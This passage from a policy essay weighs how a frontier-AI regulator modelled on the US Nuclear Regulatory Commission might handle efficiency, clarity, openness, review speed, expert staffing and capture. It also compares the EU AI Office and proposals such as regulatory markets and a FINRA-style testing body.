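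*Efficiency* would require the agency to match its demands to the risk they remove. This is much harder for AI because nobody has an accepted way to estimate the probability of an accident with an AI model, as NRC engineers do for a reactor, so the agency would need a substitute. ControlAI's threshold of computing power is easy to check, but it measures the size of a training run, not the danger of the resulting model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would instead have government scientists and security agencies define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, each with its own safeguards. This fits the principle better, but it needs far more expertise and depends on good tests. The agency could save effort elsewhere, for instance by automatically approving applications that closely resemble ones already licensed, as ControlAI proposes.

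To meet the *clarity* principle, the agency would state the purpose of every rule. If it required companies to report large training runs, it would explain which harm the reports help to prevent. It would also have to turn goals into tests. "A model must not help anyone build a biological weapon" has an obvious purpose, but a company can't know whether it has complied until the regulator specifies which tests count, how hard testers must try to get round the safeguards, and what result is acceptable. Hatz describes a proposal for "affirmative safety", under which developers must show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance. Another author in her review wants companies to settle beforehand which events they must report. A company that decided only after an event would have a strong incentive not to call it an incident.

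Under the *Reliability* principle, the NRC's rules should reflect current knowledge but also remain stable. These goals would be harder to reconcile for AI, because knowledge about the models changes so quickly. One answer is to keep the legal duty stable and revise the tests on a published schedule. For example, companies would know that they must assess whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and when the next version of the test was due. Coglianese suggests thinking of regulation more often as a leash, which moves with the technology, than as a guardrail, which stays put.

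Copying the backfit rule would be a mistake. It suits plants that run for decades, but AI companies often replace their models within months. A regulator that had to complete a long analysis before imposing a new requirement might finish after the model had gone out of use. A company can also add a filter to a model far more easily than a utility can rebuild a cooling system. Models whose weights (the numbers that make them work) are already public pose a different problem, because people can keep running their own copies and the developer can't recall them.

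### Openness and dangerous findings

Much of what *openness* requires is straightforward. The agency would publish its draft rules for comment, the list of models it had reviewed, and its findings on incidents. It would also give people affected by its decisions some way to take part in them. Publishing safety test results is harder, because a thorough test can produce exactly the information an attacker wants.

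Two disclosures by Anthropic in 2026 show where the line between publishing and withholding security findings might go. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described in detail new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, one for digital signatures and one for encryption. The attacks affected no systems then in use, so publishing them helped other researchers and endangered hardly anyone. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a more serious discovery in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

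However, the companies did publish what the public needed to respond. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, and that organisations should move to those standards quickly. Even that much lets hostile researchers know there is something to find. Publishing it was probably worth the risk, since people won't replace their encryption without a reason, and the companies point out that American labs are not the only ones doing such research.

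The government's own conduct is harder to reconcile with the principle. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", and finds it unclear why officials keep it hidden. He still approves of how the government handled the encryption findings. There is a reasonable case for the arrangement, because the NSA has technical skills that other agencies lack and intelligence officials feared that China could steal the labs' work.

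But those reasons justify hiding only the findings, not the fact that someone made a decision. The NRC already draws roughly this distinction, publishing its answers to applicants unless the underlying information is protected. An AI regulator could announce that it had held back a model, name the rule and the general type of risk, and give a date for reviewing the secrecy. Officials outside the agency who have security clearance, such as an inspector general and members of Congress, would see the rest. Sunstein's proposed report on AI dangers could similarly have a classified and an unclassified version. In a few cases, even the general type of risk might reveal too much, and the agency would have to delay the announcement too. Without outside reviewers, though, nobody could tell such a case from one in which the agency was protecting a company or itself.

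Nuclear history offers mixed evidence on whether secrecy works. Hatz recounts that before the bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep fission research secret, with limited or ambiguous success. She also describes how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. Other historians of the period she cites argue that secrecy can damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. A regulator should therefore treat secrecy as a way to give defenders more time, and should make use of that time.

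### How the European AI Office measures up

The European Commission's AI Office is the closest thing to a working regulator of frontier AI. The Commission set it up in January 2024 within its department for digital policy. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission relies on the Office to carry out this work. Neither issues licences, so a developer can release a model without asking permission.

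How independent the Office is depends on the definition. It does well by the NRC's wording, because EU law requires the Commission to give reasons for its decisions, and developers have a right to be heard before the Commission fines them and can challenge a fine in court. It does badly by the South Korean definition, because it is part of the Commission, whose political leaders can weigh a fine against trade or industrial policy. The Office also has the job of encouraging the development and use of AI in Europe, and this mix of supervision and promotion looks a lot like the AEC's double role. But the largest developers it supervises are American, while the industry it promotes is European, so critics may suspect it of favouring local companies as well as of going easy on the industry as a whole.

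The EU system is only partly open to the public. The Commission must publish a list of the models it considers to pose "systemic risk", and developers must publish a summary of their training content. Developers give more detailed technical documentation to the Office on request, but not to the public. Confidentiality rules protect trade secrets as well as security, so they cover far more than dangerous findings. Members of the public have no right comparable to the hearing that the NRC's statute gives people affected by a reactor licence.

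The Act is reasonably efficient in design, since it reserves the heaviest duties for models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, the same figure as ControlAI's. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous, and the Commission can add smaller models that are, and these exceptions make a crude threshold more proportionate. Because the Act doesn't require licensing, the Office also can't delay a release through slow paperwork, but a dangerous model may reach the public before the Office has tested it.

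The Office most resembles the NRC on clarity. The Act's central duty, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, is too vague to follow on its own. A voluntary code of practice therefore describes one way to comply, and developers who don't sign it must show that their own approach is adequate. NRC regulatory guides work almost the same way.

The record on reliability is mixed. Developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission's power to enforce them, and developers with models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. That gives companies time to adapt and is a simpler protection than the backfit rule. But in November 2025, less than nine months before the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply, the Commission proposed postponing them. Companies that had prepared on time had therefore spent money to meet a deadline that their slower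 competitors might never face.

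## Can such a regulator keep up with AI and find the experts it needs?

The NRC's principles call for decisions "without undue delay", for rules that don't keep changing, and for the "highest technical and managerial competence". Revising an AI regulator's tests on a published schedule would only partly reconcile these demands. Suppose the regulator's staff discover a new way around a model's safeguards. If they add it to the official tests at once, companies that prepared for the old tests can fairly complain of unstable rules. If they wait for the next scheduled revision, they will be approving models with a test they know is out of date. The specialists who could write the new test are probably also reviewing current applications, so those applications will have to wait.

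### How long the NRC takes

At the end of 2016, NuScale, an Oregon company, asked the NRC to certify its design for a small reactor. According to *Testimony of NuScale Power before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (Hopkins, 2020), the application ran to 12,000 pages, cost $500 million, and took more than two million engineering hours to prepare. The NRC accepted the application for review in March 2017, set a 42-month schedule, and finished its safety evaluation on time in August 2020.

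The NRC's own fees are a much smaller expense. NRC staff spent between 108,000 and 257,104 hours on each of six design certifications, with an average of about 179,000. At the 2024 rate of $317 an hour, the average comes to about $57 million. *Recommendations to Improve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Licensing and Approval Process* (Burdick, Wagner and Gehin, 2023) cites a 2019 industry estimate of $45–90 million, which is consistent with this figure. Most of the cost comes from producing the evidence, although NuScale would have needed some of that engineering anyway. Satisfying an AI regulator could therefore be expensive even if it charged no fees.

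In the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), staff assessed their NuScale review against the five principles. They concluded that they had clearly demonstrated independence and openness and had "generally achieved" the other three. Their rating for efficiency was generous, since they had never given NuScale an estimate of the resources the review would need and had exceeded their own internal estimates. But NuScale also caused delays. It applied before finishing the required piping design, reworked its emergency cooling system's valves during the review, and met its own 60-day target for answering questions only about 70% of the time. AI developers could easily cause similar delays by continuing to train a model while the regulator was testing it.

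The NRC has since become faster. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, and the commissioners authorised the construction permit two years later (NRC, 2026). The staff's technical review took less than 18 months and came in 11% under budget, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower's Natrium Advanced Reactor*. By comparison, reviews of licence applications filed since 2006 have averaged six years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy and Climate Change Mitigation* (2025). An NRC official quoted in Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026) counted seven recent reviews of advanced designs, all on or ahead of schedule and within budget.

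The 18-month figure covers only TerraPower's construction permit, and the company must apply separately for a licence to operate. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* also mentions "years-long" work with the NRC before the application. Burdick and colleagues point out that the NRC's official timetables start only once it has accepted an application and stop at the safety evaluation. They leave out the mandatory hearing, which used to add four to seven months.

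Executive Order 14300's deadlines may speed up NRC reviews further, but *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) warns that agencies without enough staff find ways around short deadlines, for instance by delaying when the review period officially starts. Any deadline Congress sets for an AI regulator should therefore run from the day a company applies.

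### What 18 months would mean for AI

On 18 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, counted it as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, or about one every twelve days. The NRC (2025) aims to decide on new advanced reactors within 18 months. At its current pace, Google would release 44 or 45 models in that time.

The comparison has limits. Seven weeks is a short period, and Google may not keep up the pace. Many releases are also small updates or cheaper versions of an existing model. A sensible regulator wouldn't fully review each one, just as the NRC doesn't review a whole plant again when its owner replaces a pump.

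A regulator could also license developers instead of models. It would examine a company's testing, security and procedures for halting a release, then let the company release most models without separate approval. An 18-month review might be tolerable if a company went through it only once. But a developer's good record with one model is weak evidence about a later model with new abilities, so the regulator would still have to examine the largest advances itself, within weeks. The arithmetic is a strong argument against a full NRC-style review of every release, but it doesn't rule out licensing.

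### Did the NRC stop nuclear power?

Blake Scholl, founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, is among the critics who expect worse than delay. He argued in 2026 that the NRC had stopped new nuclear construction and that a similar agency would do the same to AI.

Longstreth and colleagues, whose organisation wants more nuclear power, describe how regulators changed safety requirements in the 1970s and applied some of them retroactively. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC issued no new operating licences until February 1980. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the reactor licensed before the accident took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence, and the one licensed after it took thirteen.

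But the slowdown began before the accident, and partly before the NRC existed. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, when the Atomic Energy Commission was still in charge. Its licensing and inspection caseload had grown sixfold while its staff had grown by only half. Utilities were also ordering fewer reactors before Three Mile Island. Longstreth and colleagues attribute the industry's troubles partly to weaker growth in electricity demand, rising labour costs and difficulty with financing. The Congressional Research Service counts 87 American reactors that started up between 1973 and 1987, and the NRC was the regulator for most of those years.

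The 2000s provide a better test. Expecting a revival in reactor construction, the NRC expanded from 3,100 staff to more than 4,000, and by 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors. The recession, cheap shale gas and the Fukushima accident followed. The NRC eventually licensed 14 of the reactors, and utilities completed two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The other 12 also had NRC licenses, so something other than a lack of permission must have stopped them.

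Counting licences misses the projects that never reached the NRC. Burdick and colleagues argue that the time and cost of licensing can lead companies to abandon a project or never start one. Even at Vogtle, the builders had to take 180 design changes through the NRC's amendment process. The evidence suggests that regulation made reactors slower and more expensive to build, and that this hurt most when gas was cheap or demand was weak, but the NRC did not stop nuclear power single-handedly.

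Changing requirements were ruinous for utilities because they had borrowed heavily for half-built plants that earned nothing until they were finished. Such changes would usually cost AI companies much less. Delay would probably hurt AI companies more than it hurt utilities, since a model loses much of its value once a competitor releases a better one. The largest companies could most easily afford a long application, so an AI regulator that copied the NRC's reviews would be more likely to limit AI development to a few rich companies than to stop it altogether.

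### Finding the experts

Three technology policy specialists, including the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer and the former chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute, wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They expect the scarcest resource to be people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, because this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies, which can offer salaries and shares that ordinary government pay can't match.

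The NRC already has trouble finding experts, and an AI regulator would face stronger competition for them. GAO's *NRC Needs to Take Additional Actions to Prepare to License Advanced Reactors* (2023) describes the agency's continuing difficulty in hiring and keeping staff to review new reactor designs. The NRC was offering extra payments for recruitment, relocation and retention, but it had no benchmarks for judging whether they worked.

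An AI regulator might not need many specialists. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American banking groups. The same ratio for six frontier AI developers would mean 90 to 120 people, plus lawyers, security staff and rule writers. The government could afford to pay a group that size far above its normal scale if Congress allowed it. Congress has already expanded the NRC's power to hire directly, and has long required it to recover most of its budget through fees. Fees from AI companies could fund higher salaries, as long as the companies had no say over the budget.

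Good staff also need information about the models they regulate. According to the Council on Foreign Relations piece, outside testers currently see a company's models only at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. A law could require access, as the EU's already does, but staff might still not understand what they see. The NRC had full authority to question FirstEnergy about Davis-Besse, yet its staff accepted precautions they didn't fully understand.

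Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public, would be a particular danger. Officials may go easy on a company that could later hire them at several times their salary. They may also come to share the outlook of the people they deal with every day, especially if they used to work with them. But capture is hard to recognise from outside. At an annual conference in 1989, the NRC's top manager told the industry, "We do not trust you, you do not trust us." At the same conference in 2026, a nuclear company executive who had been a senior Energy Department official said that dealing with the NRC now "feels like a partnership". Longstreth and colleagues count this as progress, and it may be, but a captured agency would get the same praise. A better test is how often the NRC's staff still make applicants change something important.

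### Four remedies and their costs

A regulator can cope with fast change by starting with broad duties and adding detailed rules later. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for frontier AI. A broad duty, or principle, might require AI systems to be "safe and secure", while a rule would specify exactly how to test them. These principles would bind companies, whereas the NRC's five bind the regulator. A broad duty still applies when someone discovers a new kind of attack, but it fits poorly with the NRC's principle of clarity, because companies can't be sure in advance what will satisfy the duty.

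Schuett and colleagues accept this drawback on the basis of several stated assumptions. The most important here is that regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, since it is usually easier to criticise a plan than to invent one. But a regulator who can't design a good safety test may also fail to notice when a company's test is flawed. They therefore want close oversight and an urgent effort to build up regulators' abilities, so their approach postpones the detailed rules without reducing the need for experts.

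In 2000, the NRC moved in the opposite direction, from detailed prescriptions to an inspection system that gave companies more freedom. But it could measure how well their plants were running. An AI regulator would have no equally reliable measure, so broad duties would be riskier for AI than the NRC's experience suggests.

Continuous supervision addresses the problem of speed more directly. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began stationing two resident inspectors at every plant. In an AI version, a permanent team would follow each developer, with the right to see test results and internal documents, question staff and attend meetings. When a new model arrived, the team would already know the company's methods and the previous model, so it could reach a judgement much sooner. It could also watch how the company used a powerful model internally before releasing it, which a review at release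 would miss.

The team wouldn't have to be based at the company. Reactor inspectors have pumps and valves to look at, but most evidence about AI is digital and can be reviewed remotely. British bank supervisors, for example, generally work from their own offices. Visits would make sense for examining a model's weights, since giving the regulator its own copy would create another target for thieves.

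Supervision strains independence more than any other principle, because it depends on long relationships and leaves a lot to each supervisor's judgement. It also strains openness, since companies will expect confidentiality in return for candour. Peter Wills, who argued in 2025 for supervising AI developers, suggests moving supervisors between companies at least every five years and making them wait several years before joining one they have supervised. These protections are reasonable, but rotation would waste some of what supervisors have learned about a company, and a long wait would deter AI researchers whose skills may soon be out of date.

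Another option is to let private firms do much of the regulating. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that the government set the required outcomes, then license and audit private regulators that compete to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. Private regulators could pay market salaries and invest in new testing technology, while elected governments would still decide how much risk to accept. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system might well cover.

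This would strain independence, because a company that chooses its own regulator may prefer a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits to prevent that. Audits could work for harms that are frequent enough to count, such as fraudulent bank transactions, one of their examples, but they would work much less well for rare catastrophes. If no AI system caused a disaster in five years, the government couldn't tell whether a private regulator had been careful or lucky. Hadfield and Clark don't claim that their model suits every case, and it seems poorly suited to catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

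Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the proposal that got furthest in Washington. On 14 July 2026 he called for a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Companies would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan that the Trump administration was considering that month.

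Thirty days is much closer to the industry's pace than 18 months. If Google kept releasing a model every twelve days and submitted each one for the full thirty, the body would have two or three Google models under test at any time. That seems manageable with enough staff, whom an industry-funded body could pay. But Hassabis runs one of the companies it would test, and industry funding makes it harder for the body to stay independent. The Council on Foreign Relations piece compares this arrangement to banks paying the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the problem by having more public governors than industry ones, though critics worry that the public governors' interests can shift over time.

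The same authors suggest that industry could pay for shared testing equipment, but that none of its money should go towards deciding what counts as "safe" or "tested". This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though the testers could still hope for jobs at the companies. It also wouldn't solve a security problem that FINRA has never had. A body with early access to every leading American model would be a prime target for foreign spies, and some of its findings would be national security secrets. To protect these secrets, it would have to work closely with the intelligence agencies, which would make it harder for the public and allied governments to trust its results.
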